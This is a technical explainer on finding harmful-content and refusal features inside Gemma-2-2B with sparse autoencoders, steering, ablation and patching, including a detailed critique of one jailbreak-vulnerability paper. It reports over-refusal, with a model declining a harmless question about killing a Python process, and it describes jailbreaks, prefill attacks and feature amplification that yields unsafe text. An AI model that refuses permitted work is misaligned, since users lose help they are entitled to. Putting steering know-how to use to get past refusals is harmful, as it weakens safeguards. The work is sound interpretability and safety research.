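# Concept-aligned token analysis: locating harmful-content representations inside language models

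## Background: how a model's internal states are read and tested

Concept-aligned token analysis is a method for studying how large language models produce harmful text. A researcher starts with words that belong to a harmful concept, finds the places in a prompt where the model's internal state aligns with that concept, and treats the internal components active there as possible causes of unsafe output. In *From Concept-Aligned Tokens to Vulnerable Features*, Das, Chadha and colleagues (2026) applied the method to Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, to look for the source of its vulnerability to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to comply with requests it would normally decline.

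The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which studies how a neural network computes its outputs. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) count work as mechanistic only if it examines the model's internals and supports its causal claims by changing those internals. Most of the difficulty is in supporting the causal claims. It is easy to find something inside a model that becomes active at the word "bomb", but much harder to show that it plays any part when the model explains how to build one.

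### Safety training, refusal and over-refusal

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text across a vast body of writing, which doesn't teach it to decline requests. Developers then add safety training, in which they search for prompts that produce bad answers (red-teaming) and train the model further on judgements of its replies. This trains the model to respond to harmful requests with a refusal, a reply that declines the request.

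This aim conflicts with usefulness. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) point out in *XSTest* that a model that refused everything would be harmless but also useless. In practice the failure is milder. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, describe over-refusal as declining safe instructions that look like harmful ones. Röttger and colleagues wrote safe prompts of this kind and paired them with unsafe counterparts. One pair asks about killing a Python process (stopping a running computer program) and killing a person. *Think Before Refusal* (2025) prints one model's reply to the programming question: "I cannot provide assistance with illegal or harmful activities." This question is a convenient test case for everything below because it is a harmless request that uses a violent verb.

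### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "How can I kill a Python process?" is about eight tokens. A rarer word such as "photoperiodism" may be split into several, so anyone who uses words to search a model's internal states has to decide which token to look at.

The model turns each token into a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers (26 in Gemma-2-2B). The running vector at a token position is the residual stream. Each layer contains an attention block and an MLP block (short for multi-layer perceptron), and both add their output to the vector instead of overwriting it. Leaving out a rescaling step, layer $\ell$ computes

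$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

The vector at any depth is the token's starting vector plus everything the blocks have added so far. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores determine the model's next token. Vocabulary readouts, such as the recent Jacobian lens, use the same matrix to convert vectors from earlier layers into ranked lists of tokens.

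An attention block moves information between positions using several heads. Each head computes a "query" from the vector at the current position, and a "key" and a "value" from the vector at each position up to and including the current one. The better a key matches the query, the more of the corresponding value the head adds to the current position. The MLP block works on one position at a time (*Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, 2025).

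Because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, the prompts "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?" produce identical vectors at "kill" in every layer. The prompts first differ two tokens later, so measurements can distinguish the harmless question from the harmful one only from that point on.

An MLP block is easiest to understand as a sum over its neurons:

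$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = \sum_i n_i(h)\, v_i + b, \qquad n_i(h) = \sigma(k_i \cdot h + c_i).$$

Neuron $i$ compares the incoming vector with its own fixed vector $k_i$, and the function $\sigma$ turns the result into an activation $n_i$, which is near zero when the match is poor. The neuron then scales another fixed vector, $v_i$, by that activation and adds it to the residual stream. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) proposed that $k_i$ detects a pattern in the text so far and $v_i$ favours the tokens that tend to follow it. Recent models use a more complex "gated" formula for the activation, but each neuron still writes a scaled fixed vector, as *Weight Patching* (2026) explains. A neuron therefore uses separate vectors for detecting and writing, and the equation doesn't require them to concern the same subject.

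### Directions and features

A direction is a vector considered without regard to its length. The usual measure of whether two vectors $u$ and $w$ point the same way is cosine similarity,

$$\cos(u,w) = \frac{u \cdot w}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert w \rVert},$$

which runs from 1 (same direction) through 0 (perpendicular) to −1 (opposite). Shrink the residual stream to three numbers and let $(1,2,2)$, of length 3, stand for a concept. A token with the vector $(3,0,4)$, of length 5, has the dot product $3+0+8=11$ with it, so the cosine is $11/15$, about 0.73. For $(0,-4,3)$ the dot product is −2 and the cosine about −0.13. Doubling either token vector would leave its cosine unchanged.

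A concept direction is a vector that corresponds to a concept in a model's internal states. One common way to compute it is to average the model's vectors over texts that have some property, then subtract the average over texts that lack it. Das and colleagues call a token concept-aligned when its vector has a cosine above zero with at least one of their concept directions. These methods assume that concepts correspond to straight directions, which Barez and colleagues treat as a useful approximation that holds for some concepts and fails for others.

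Two kinds of direction matter especially for safety. A harmfulness signal is internal evidence that the model represents a request or text as harmful, and a refusal signal is evidence that it is about to decline. *HARC* (2026) computes a separate direction for each and measures them at different tokens of the prompt.

Individual neurons make poor units for this kind of search, because many of them respond to several unrelated concepts. A popular explanation is that models pack more concepts into a vector than it has numbers, by giving them directions that overlap slightly. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to unpack them. An SAE is a separate network that researchers train on a model's internal vectors, and in the notation of Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, with $h$ for the vector, it has two steps:

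$$a = \sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}} h + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\, a + b_{\mathrm{dec}}.$$

The encoder turns $h$ into a much longer list of activations $a$ (16,384 in the SAEs that Das and colleagues use), nearly all zero for any given token. The decoder approximates $h$ with $\hat{h}$, the sum of the columns of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$, each multiplied by its activation. In the standard version, training minimises $\lVert h-\hat{h}\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert a \rVert_1$. The first term penalises reconstruction error, and the second penalises the total activation, so that few entries stay above zero. An analysis that uses only the SAE cannot detect anything in $h$ that $\hat{h}$ fails to reproduce.

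A feature is one of those learned columns, together with the activation that measures how strongly it is present at a token. A feature group is a set of features that a researcher collects because they are active on the same tokens or cluster together. Barez and colleagues reserve the word "feature" for structures that both predict a concept and affect behaviour, whereas Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use it for any subspace and leave the subspace's meaning to be tested. The looser sense is safer for SAEs because their training objective has terms for reconstruction and sparsity but none for meaning or behaviour.

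A feature's meaning comes from a label, usually written by another language model. Researchers run a large body of text through the model being studied, collect the passages where the feature is most active, and ask the second model what they have in common. A feature is labelled "violence", for example, if the labelling model described those passages as violent. A good label predicts where the feature will be active on new text, but Joshi and colleagues stress that it does not confirm anything about the feature's causal role.

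### Observing and intervening

Joshi and colleagues sort interpretability evidence by a scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl that separates correlation from causation, and use refusal as their example. If the vectors at some layer predict well whether the model will refuse, then refusal can be decoded from that layer, but the layer doesn't necessarily compute it. An earlier layer might encode something else that affects both the vectors and the reply. Later layers may not even use the information.

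To go further, an experimenter has to change something inside the model while it runs. This literature relies mainly on three interventions.

*Steering* adds a direction $v$ to the residual stream, $\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. For example, adding twice $(1,2,2)$ to the token vector $(3,0,4)$ gives $(5,4,8)$ and raises its cosine with $(1,2,2)$ from 0.73 to 0.94. With an SAE, the experimenter raises one feature's activation, and the decoder rebuilds the vector.

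*Ablation* removes a component. The crude way is to set its activation to zero. Replacing the activation with its average over many texts is a little better, since zero has no special meaning in the model. Ablating a direction $w$ means subtracting the part of $h$ along $w$: $\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$. For example, removing the concept direction $w = (1,2,2)$ from $h = (3,0,4)$ leaves roughly $(1.78, -2.44, 1.56)$, whose cosine with $w$ is exactly zero before rounding.

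*Patching* replaces an internal value with the value from a different run. An experimenter could run the question about killing a person, save the vector at the final question mark, then run the Python question with that vector in place of its own and see whether a refusal becomes more likely. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer patching to ablation because the choice of prompts controls what varies. Both questions here are in English and contain "kill", so the patch cannot pick up components that only handle those shared features. For the same reason, the result applies only to the difference between these two prompts.

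A positive result from any of these supports only a narrow conclusion. If changing a component changes refusal, Joshi and colleagues would conclude that intervening there changes refusal under the tested conditions, but not that the component is *the* refusal mechanism. Barez and colleagues warn that a single steering intervention can also disturb several features at once, or work through a pathway that the model does not ordinarily use.

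### Sufficient and necessary

A component is sufficient for a behaviour if supplying it produces the behaviour, and necessary if the behaviour fails without it. Heimersheim and Nanda match these properties to the two directions of patching between a "clean" prompt, on which the behaviour occurs, and a "corrupted" prompt, on which it does not. Copying a clean value into the corrupted run tests sufficiency by checking whether the behaviour returns, while copying a corrupted value into the clean run tests necessity by checking whether the behaviour fails.

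Showing that a component is necessary for a behavior does not show that it is sufficient, or the reverse. If a harmful answer requires both components A and B, removing either one stops it, but restoring A alone does not bring it back while B is missing. If either component is enough, restoring A alone brings the answer back, but removing A alone has no effect because B still produces the answer. An experimenter who only ablated components one at a time would then conclude that A plays no part. This matters in practice because real models contain backup components that take over when the usual ones are disabled.

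Steering tests whether a feature is sufficient for a behaviour, but only in a weak sense. A large enough $\alpha$ can drive the residual stream to values that ordinary text never produces. If the model then writes something harmful, a push of that size was enough to cause it, but the model may not rely on the same feature when a jailbreak succeeds without steering. Ablating the feature during a successful jailbreak would test that reliance more directly. Barez and colleagues describe a stricter sufficiency test, in which the experimenter replaces everything *outside* the component and checks whether the behaviour persists.

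Each of these tests needs a control, because disturbing almost any part of a model will change its output in some way. Barez and colleagues call for a comparison with an equal number of random components. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, sets three conditions for accepting a proposed mechanism: restoring the component must restore the behaviour, ablating it must destroy the behaviour, and the effect must carry over to examples not used in the search.

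### Three claims about one feature

Imagine that a researcher finds an SAE feature with a high activation at "kill", and that its label reads "killing and violence". It is tempting to slide between three claims about it:

- it responds to a harmful word;
- it represents harm;
- it drives unsafe output.

Observation is enough to establish that the feature *responds* to the word "kill". Its activation at that word is equally high in the Python question and the question about a person, because the model's vectors there are the same. Knowing that the feature responds to the word therefore doesn't help determine which request is dangerous.

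A feature that represents harm would have to depend on the purpose of the request. Its activation should be low at the end of the Python question and high at the end of the question about killing a person. It should also be high for a harmful request in everyday words, such as how to get into a neighbour's house unnoticed while they are away. A single pair of prompts cannot show that a feature represents harm, because a feature that only tracks mentions of people would also be low for the "kill" question about software and high for the one about a person.

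Testing whether the feature *drives unsafe output* requires interventions, and the effect may be the opposite of what the feature's label suggests. A safety-trained model has to recognise harm in order to refuse it, so a feature that represents harm accurately may feed into refusal. Amplifying that feature would then make the model refuse even the Python question, and ablating it would make harmful answers more likely. Conversely, a feature that pushes the model towards agreeing or giving step-by-step instructions could make harmful answers more likely while being inactive at every violent word in the prompt, so a search that starts from harmful words would tend to miss it.

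What counts as unsafe output also matters. Amplifying the "kill" feature strongly enough on the Python question may make the model start writing about murder. A judge might well score that text as harmful, although it is of no practical use to anyone.

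## Choosing the words and tokens that stand for a harmful concept

A search that starts from words needs a rule for which words count as harmful and where in a prompt to look for them. The analysis misses any feature that is active only at tokens the rule doesn't select. Das and colleagues take words from an unsafe answer and look for related tokens in the question that led to it. Other researchers write a word list in advance, train classifiers that score every token, or delete tokens one at a time and measure how a toxicity score changes.

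### From an unsafe answer to a concept direction

Das and colleagues draw their examples from BeaverTails, a public dataset of adversarial prompts and model responses labeled with 14 categories of harm. They take up to 20 prompts per category, 265 in total, and use only those with a single unsafe label, because if a response involved both drugs and theft, for example, it would be unclear which harm a given word belonged to. A larger model, Grok-4-1-fast-non-reasoning, then extracts the words and phrases with negative sentiment from each response. Gemma-2-2B could not do this because it repeated tokens or continued the adversarial prompt.

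A separate network takes each extracted word, written as a short description, and outputs a concept direction for layer 20. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) introduced this generator alongside a benchmark for methods that detect concepts inside a model and steer with them. The generator saves a lot of work because computing directions by averaging would require new texts for each concept, and one response may contain several.

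The next step compares the directions from one response, $s_1,\dots,s_m$, with the layer-20 vector $h_j$ of each prompt token $t_j$. The concept-aligned tokens $T^+$ and the best-scoring token $t^*$ are

$$T^{+}=\{\,t_j : \max_i \cos(h_j,s_i)>0\,\}, \qquad t^{*}=\arg\max_{t_j\in T^{+}}\ \max_i \cos(h_j,s_i).$$

For the question about getting into a neighbour's house unnoticed, the response might yield a direction for "burglary". If the cosine with that direction is −0.02 at "How", 0.03 at "into" and 0.21 at "unnoticed", then "into" and "unnoticed" count equally as aligned tokens, although "unnoticed" scores highest of the three. The paper uses the highest-scoring token, $t^*$, in a separate analysis that relies on a single token.

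Zero has some precedent as a cut-off. ReFT-r1, one of the methods that Wu and colleagues test, learns a direction $w$ for each concept and scores a token by $\mathrm{ReLU}(h\cdot w)$, which equals the dot product when that is positive and zero otherwise. Like $T^+$, it therefore counts any positive dot product as a match. But the ReFT-r1 score keeps the size of the dot product, so a weak match gets a low score, whereas a token is either in $T^+$ or not. Neuronpedia's *Gemma-2-2B-IT* page lists about 16,000 ReFT-r1 directions for layer 20 of the instruction-tuned model.

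### How many tokens pass the above-zero rule

A token passes if its cosine with at least one direction is positive, so each extra direction makes the rule looser. If each cosine were independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, a token compared with five directions would fail with probability $(1/2)^5 = 1/32$ and pass about 97% of the time. The rule would remove less than one token on average from a 20-token prompt. Five is only an illustration, since Das and colleagues don't report how many words Grok extracts per response.

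The table gives the pass rate for a token vector that points in a random direction. Real cosines don't behave like coin tosses, partly because related words such as "burglary", "theft" and "robbery" should have similar directions, so a token that fails against one will probably fail against the others.

| Number of concept directions | Directions perpendicular | Directions 60° apart | Directions identical |
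|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 67% | 50% |
| 5 | 97% | 83% | 50% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 91% | 50% |

For $m$ directions at 60° to one another, the chance of failing against all of them is $1/(m+1)$. Some evidence suggests that the overlap can be extreme. In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) computed directions for 55 kinds of harm in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. In all but one layer, a single direction accounted for at least 95% of the variation among the 55. They measured the outputs of attention blocks and used a different method from the AxBench generator, so the figure may not carry over, but it is evidence against treating five harm directions as five independent tests.

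A more serious complication is that the vectors in a language model usually have a large component in common. Write each token vector as $h_j=\mu+d_j$, where $\mu$ is the average over ordinary text and $d_j$ is what distinguishes this token. Then

$$s\cdot h_j = s\cdot\mu + s\cdot d_j .$$

The first term is the same for every token. If it is large and positive, all tokens pass, and if it is large and negative, none do, whatever the words mean. Das and colleagues note that some prompts may have no aligned tokens, though they don't say how many. Under the coin-toss assumption with five directions, only about one in a trillion eight-token prompts would have none, but such prompts would be unsurprising if the shared term were large and negative.

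Even without an offset, zero is a lenient threshold. The residual stream of Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 dimensions, and the cosine between two random vectors with that many dimensions has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{2304}$, or about 0.02. A token with a cosine of 0.02 therefore counts as aligned, even though two random vectors would often have a cosine that high.

The standard remedy is to calibrate. Yang, Zhao and Li (2026), in *J-Anchor*, describe a defence against attacks that write the opening of a model's reply for it, and they warn that raw projections are "not directly comparable across layers, axes, or token positions". They measure cosines on 500 benign prompts with their reference responses, then subtract the benign mean and divide by the benign standard deviation:

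$$z = \frac{\cos(h,u)-\mu_{\text{benign}}}{\sigma_{\text{benign}}}.$$

Suppose that benign cosines with some direction average 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.04. A token at 0.08 passes the above-zero rule even though it is slightly *less* aligned with the direction than the average benign token ($z=-0.5$). If the benign mean were −0.10 instead, a token at −0.01 would fail the rule despite a $z$ of 2.25. Calibration lets us read a threshold as a number of standard deviations from the benign mean, but we still need to choose a sensible one, since about half of benign tokens would have $z>0$.

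Das and colleagues don't report what share of tokens pass, for either harmful or harmless prompts. They could have compared the two, because Grok wrote a benign version of every prompt for a later steering test. If 90% of tokens passed in both versions, alignment would carry almost no information about harm, and "all harm-aligned tokens" would mean nearly the whole prompt. Their central comparison, between the full aligned set and the single best token, would then have to be described as one between nearly the whole prompt and a single token.

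The best-scoring token is less sensitive to the threshold. If the top score is 0.21, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.05 changes nothing. The best-scoring token is still sensitive to the offsets, because if "burglary" has an average cosine of 0.15 with ordinary text and "theft" has −0.05, the maximum will nearly always come from "burglary". A harmless prompt also has a best-scoring token if any of its tokens passes the threshold.

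### Response words, sentiment, layer and model

Taking words from the response helps because a response often states a harm that the prompt only implies. The question about the neighbour's house contains no violent or criminal word, but an answer might well mention burglary and broken locks. The comparison uses vectors rather than spelling, so "unnoticed" can align with "burglary", whereas a fixed list would find "unnoticed" only if it contained that word.

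It also assumes that whatever produces the harmful content of an answer is visible at prompt tokens with related meaning, which may not hold for features that promote compliance. The words are also specific to a response from the dataset, which Gemma-2-2B did not write. Gemma's own answer to the same prompt might be unsafe in another way, or safe.

Negative sentiment is a rough substitute for harm. "Unfortunately", "illegal" and "victim" are negative, but they are at least as common in refusals and warnings as in harmful instructions. Instructions for making a weapon may consist almost entirely of neutral words such as "mix", "attach" and "minutes". Grok also writes the benign versions of the prompts and scores the harmfulness of Gemma's output, so any quirk in how it classifies harm affects both the word selection and the final evaluation. Das and colleagues acknowledge a possible bias in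 its scoring.

They select tokens at layer 20 and then read features at those tokens in all 26 layers. They justify this choice by citing earlier work in which concept similarity was strongest at middle layers, although layer 20 is about three quarters of the way up. The more practical reason seems to be that a generator was available for that layer. By layer 20, attention has moved a good deal of information between positions. A question mark may align with "burglary" there because its vector has absorbed the meaning of the whole question, but in layer 1 the vector at the same position mostly represents a question mark. The analysis would then include early-layer features that have no connection to burglary.

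The generator produces directions for the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B, but the experiments use the base model. Das and colleagues justify this by analogy with SAEs, citing reports that SAEs trained on a base model also work well on its instruction-tuned version. Those reports concern transfer in the opposite direction, and they judge it by a different criterion. An SAE transfers if it still reconstructs vectors accurately, whereas the above-zero rule depends on the signs of small cosines, which a modest shift in the average vector can flip. The two models are also especially likely to differ on harm, because safety training targets it. Running the selection on both models and counting the tokens that change status would show how much this matters.

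### Word lists fixed in advance

A list that researchers write before the experiment avoids some of these problems, because anyone can inspect it and it doesn't vary with the response. Yang and colleagues use one list for refusal ("sorry", "cannot", "unable", "decline") and another for harmfulness ("illegal", "unethical", "dangerous", "malicious"), with some entries in Chinese and Russian. They try each word in four forms: as written, with a space in front, with a capital letter, and with both. They keep only the forms that the model's tokenizer encodes as a single token, so the same word can be on the list for one model and missing for another.

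To recover some of the losses, they add every vocabulary token that begins with certain stems, such as "apolog" for refusal. A stem as short as "harm" would also match "harmony", though "illicit" is fairly safe. They also add the last token of "can't", which in many tokenizers is just an ending shared with "don't" and "isn't".

Most of the harmfulness list consists of words for judging a request. "Bomb" and "kill" are not on it, so the verb in the Python question doesn't match any entry. Yang and colleagues use the list to find directions inside the model, not to search the text of the prompt. They take the vector that the model's final matrix assigns to each listed token, subtract the average over the vocabulary, and use the Jacobian lens to convert the result into a direction in an earlier layer. They then reduce the harmfulness directions to the one axis that best accounts for them all.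 This limits the influence of a single odd entry such as "wrong", which is used in arithmetic as well as ethics.

*Silent Alarm* (Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues, 2026) builds larger word lists for JADR (Jacobian Assessment of Danger Recognition), a protocol that counts how many of the listed words appear in the top 100 of a vocabulary readout at the end of the prompt. The paper sorts its English, Chinese and Russian words into six groups.

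| Group | Number of words | English examples |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 170 | unsafe, cannot, illegal, apologize |
| Harm | 84 | weapon, malware, poison |
| Evasion | 49 | bypass, conceal, stealth |
| Compliance | 47 | sure, step, guide, recipe |
| Hedging | 22 | usually, probably, maybe |
| Softening | 16 | however, instead, rather |

Extracting tokens by negative sentiment would probably mix the safety group with the harm group and miss most of the compliance group. But JADR's safety group is also mixed, since it contains both "dangerous", which is evidence of a harmfulness signal, and "cannot", which is evidence of a refusal signal. Yang and colleagues separate these two signals.

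Prosvirnin and colleagues froze the lists before the evaluation, so they could not adjust the words to improve the results. This protection is incomplete because the lists contain only token forms that had already appeared in the readouts of the six models evaluated. A new model might express the same ideas in unlisted forms. The protocol also works with single tokens, so it can miss multi-word expressions and descriptions that avoid the listed vocabulary. Prosvirnin and colleagues acknowledge that the protocol underestimates recognition in such cases.

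They describe their main statistic as robust to changes in the list because it depends only on how prompts rank, not on the size of the counts. This is true if a change scales every count equally, but adding a word that appears mainly after harmless prompts could still change the ranking.

### Where keyword matching fails

In *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026) frankly describe how a keyword score went wrong. They tested ways of protecting Llama-2-7B against further training on harmful data, and one of their measures was a harm score for the model's responses. The score adds ten points for each of 31 keywords present, up to 100. Keywords count even inside longer words, so "harmless" counts as "harm" and "drugstore" as "drug". A sentence containing "skills", "pharmacist" and "establish" would score 30, because those words contain "kill", "harm" and "stab".

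Better matching would fix those cases, but refusals can still score as harmful because they contain harmful words. The paper's example, a refusal that declines to "address" a request and calls it "harmful and illegal", scores 30, while a dangerous answer with none of the 31 keywords scores 0. A successful attack can therefore lower the score by replacing refusals with compliant answers. In one of the defended models, the average fell from 24 to 20 after the attack, even though the refusal rate had dropped from 100% to 20%. The test used only ten prompts, but this flaw in the score doesn't depend on sample size. Akram and colleagues rely mainly on an external moderation score instead.

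Lists of refusal phrases fail in a similar way. Prosvirnin and colleagues used a pattern that matches refusals at the start of a response, and it gave one safety-trained model a refusal rate of 0.00 on dangerous prompts. The model's responses all began with "It is important to clarify that your request is illegal" and then offered something safer. Akram and colleagues include "illegal" in their refusal patterns, which would count every one of these responses as a refusal. Their harm score would also add ten points for the same word.

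These scores grade whole responses, whereas concept-aligned token analysis selects tokens in a prompt. Similar spelling does not cause false matches in the vector comparison, since "skill" and "kill" are different tokens with different vectors. However, some words are used both to describe harm and to refuse. A direction for "illegal" may align with tokens where the model represents a reason to decline, and the selection rule does not distinguish those from tokens that contribute to a harmful answer. Words for compliance are also ambiguous. Prosvirnin and colleagues attribute much of the compliance vocabulary that appears on dangerous prompts to polite refusals, which tend to "provide" alternatives.

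### Probes that score every token

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal vectors. It can score every token without a word list. For each of their 55 kinds of harm, from employment scams to weapons, Shah and colleagues trained a linear probe

$$f_k(x)=\sigma(w_k\cdot x+b_k),$$

where $\sigma$ converts the result into a number between 0 and 1. The weight vector $w_k$ serves as the concept direction. The learned constant $b_k$ does a job that the above-zero rule leaves undone: the score exceeds one half when $w_k\cdot x$ exceeds $-b_k$, so the training data set the threshold.

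Each probe learned from only ten harmful prompts of its own kind and ten ordinary instructions. Accuracy averaged 0.90 on held-out examples from the same sources but 0.65 on other datasets. Shah and colleagues then scored the words in 300 passages from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text openings, and listed the ten highest-scoring words for several kinds of harm. The list for employment scams in layer 11 includes "culprit" (0.96) and "warned" (0.96), which seem relevant, but also "say" (0.94) and "top" (0.93). The lists for weapons in layer 16 and data theft in layer 19 share nine of their ten words, including "Halifax", "spokesman" and "the".

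These overlaps are consistent with the 55 directions nearly collapsing into one. The probes may largely be measuring a general difference between the harmful questions and the ordinary instructions, which could involve topic or style as well as harm. Shah and colleagues suggest that the probes may pick up patterns of contextual usage. They trained the probes on the vectors at all tokens, so even a "the" inside a harmful question presumably counted as an example of harm.

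The results look much better on a prompt that the researchers wrote to contain several kinds of harm, with high scores on phrases such as "confidential company databases". A heatmap shows these scores after rescaling, with the lowest score in each prompt set to 0 and the highest to 1. Every prompt therefore has a bright red token, even a harmless one. Picking out the highest-scoring token has the same weakness unless its score is compared with a benign baseline, because every prompt has a highest-scoring token.

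### Deleting a token and measuring the change

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SafeLLM*, work on the response instead of the prompt. Their aim is to find the token most responsible for a harmful answer and edit the model's weights so that it stops producing it. They first define a toxicity score for a text $X$,

$$f(X)=\alpha P_{\text{toxic}}(X)+(1-\alpha)P_{\text{LLM}}(X),$$

where $P_{\text{toxic}}$ comes from an external classifier and $P_{\text{LLM}}$ is the probability that the model itself, when asked, labels the text harmful. The impact of a token $w_i$ is the drop in the score when they delete it:

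$$\Delta P(w_i)=f(X)-f(X\setminus w_i).$$

For example, if a response scores 0.8 and deleting "explosive" lowers the score to 0.5, the impact of "explosive" is 0.3. Unlike a word list, this measure accounts for context. Deleting "not" from "do not mix these chemicals" should raise the score, so "not" would have a negative impact.

Repetition can hide a word's importance. If a response mentions both "bomb" and "explosive", deleting either one may barely change the score, so both words will appear unimportant. The measure also reflects the classifier that scores the text more than the model that wrote it. A token can make the classifier label a text as toxic without being connected to why the model wrote that text.

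Once the toxicity score has flagged a response, the algorithm printed by Li and colleagues chooses its target by ranking the tokens, not by deletion. Each token's rank depends on how strongly the MLP blocks push the model towards producing it, multiplied by the logarithm of the token's probability. The ranking does not use toxicity, so an innocuous word that the MLP blocks promote strongly is as eligible as a dangerous one. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so multiplying by it can reverse the ranking. For example, if two tokens each have probability 0.5 and their MLP contributions are 5 and 1, the products are about −3.5 and −0.7. The algorithm selects the maximum, which belongs to the token with the weaker contribution. The implementation may use absolute values or some other convention, but the formula as printed would not reliably find the token that the MLP blocks promote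 most.

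## From tokens to groups of features

After finding a prompt's aligned tokens, Das and colleagues look up which SAE features are active at those tokens. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) provides SAEs for every layer of Gemma-2-2B. With 16,384 features in each of 26 layers, there are about 426,000 candidates. This stage narrows them to sets of three, small enough to test by amplification.

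### Activations and seeds

For each layer $\ell$, Das and colleagues build a matrix $A'_\ell$ with one row per feature and one column per aligned token, so each row shows how active one feature is across those tokens. Most rows contain only zeros. According to Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing SAE features, an average of about 75 features are active per token in the layer-23 SAE. Ten aligned tokens could then activate at most about 750 features, which leaves over 95% of the rows empty.

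The next step is to choose seeds, the features around which groups will form. There are two ways to do this:

$$\mathcal{F}=\{\arg\max_f A_{20}[t,f] : t\in T^+\}, \qquad \mathcal{F}'_\ell=\operatorname*{top\text{-}2}_f A_\ell[t^*,f].$$

The set $\mathcal{F}$ contains the most active feature at each aligned token in layer 20, and these features are the seeds in every layer. The set $\mathcal{F}'_\ell$ contains the two most active features at the best-aligned token $t^*$, chosen separately in each layer.

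The method seems to use $\mathcal{F}$ incorrectly. Each layer has its own SAE, so feature 5464 in layer 20 and feature 5464 in layer 23 are unrelated despite sharing a number. But the printed formula applies the layer-20 numbers to the matrices of the other 25 layers. A feature picked by an arbitrary number has less than a 5% chance of being active on any of ten tokens, so the seed's row would usually be empty, and its group would consist of other features that are inactive or nearly so. The code may match features between layers in a way the paper doesn't describe. If it doesn't, these seeds make sense only in layer 20.

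### The three grouping rules

All three rules use Ward clustering. It starts with every feature in a cluster of its own and repeatedly merges the two clusters $P$ and $Q$ with the lowest merging cost,

$$\Delta(P,Q)=\frac{|P|\,|Q|}{|P|+|Q|}\,\lVert \mu_P-\mu_Q\rVert^2,$$

where $|P|$ is the number of features in $P$ and $\mu_P$ is their average profile. Recording every merge gives a tree, with single features as leaves and one cluster of everything at the root.

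- **Cluster rule.** Start from the seeds in $\mathcal{F}$, cluster the rows of $A'_\ell$, and stop when $K$ clusters remain. A seed's group is the cluster that contains it. Keep the three features with the highest mean activation over the aligned tokens.
- **Linkage rule.** Start from the seeds in $\mathcal{F}'_\ell$ and build the whole tree from $A'_\ell$. A seed's group is the subtree around it, which may grow only while the merged cluster has fewer than 50 features (elsewhere the paper allows exactly 50). The group may be empty.
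- **Single-token rule.** Start from the seeds in $\mathcal{F}'_\ell$ and apply the linkage rule to the activations at $t^*$ alone.

The paper doesn't give a value for $K$. For the linkage and single-token rules, it says only that a "linkage-based analysis" picks the final three features.

The question about getting into a neighbour's house illustrates the rules. Suppose that its aligned tokens are "into", "unnoticed" and "away", that "unnoticed" is $t^*$, and that layer 20 has only four features.

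| Feature | into | unnoticed | away | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | 0 | 9 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Hiding places | 1 | 6 | 1 | 2.7 |
| How-to questions | 9 | 8 | 9 | 8.7 |
| Movement | 8 | 1 | 8 | 5.7 |

The lowest-scoring merge joins secrecy and hiding places, at 5.5. The next joins how-to questions and movement, at 25.5. Under the cluster rule, the seeds are secrecy (strongest at "unnoticed") and how-to questions (strongest at the other two tokens). With $K=2$, each seed's group also includes the feature it merged with. With $K=1$, all four features form one group, and ranking by the mean keeps how-to questions, movement and secrecy but drops hiding places, which is more relevant to burglary than two of the features kept. So the result depends on the missing value of $K$, and ranking by the mean favours features that are active on every token.

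The linkage rule has the same two seeds here because secrecy and how-to questions are the strongest features at "unnoticed". If we lower the cap to two features to suit the small example, the rule also returns the same two pairs. Movement ends up in a group even though "unnoticed" barely activates it.

The single-token rule uses only the "unnoticed" column, so the four features are represented by the numbers 9, 6, 8 and 1. The closest pair is now secrecy and how-to questions, and both seeds return that pair. These two features have little in common except their strength at one token.

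### One token or the full matrix

The example follows the paper's description of the single-token rule, but the formula printed beneath that description applies the linkage function to the full matrix $A'_\ell$, which contains all the aligned tokens. The discrepancy matters because the paper's central result is that a single token works about as well as the full set.

If the description is right, the clustering has no co-activation to measure, because each feature has only one value. All 75 or so features active at $t^*$ are active together there, so the tree can only sort them by strength. Since the seeds are the two strongest features, their groups will mostly consist of the next strongest. Amplifying the three most active features at $t^*$ without clustering would be much simpler, and Das and colleagues don't report whether this works equally well. A good result for the single-token rule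 could still show that one token is enough to find features worth amplifying, but it wouldn't support their further claim that harmful behaviour is carried by "a subgroup of co-activating features".

If the formula is right instead, the single-token rule has the same seeds, matrix and cap as the linkage rule, so the two must return identical groups. The rules would also no longer compare one token with many, because $t^*$ would determine only the seeds, while all the aligned tokens would shape the groups. But Das and colleagues report that far fewer prompts were steerable under the linkage rule. They attribute this to its cap, which the formula also imposes on the single-token rule. The code must therefore differ from the formula. The simplest guess is that it uses only the activations at $t^*$, as described, though it might instead use the full matrix without the cap.

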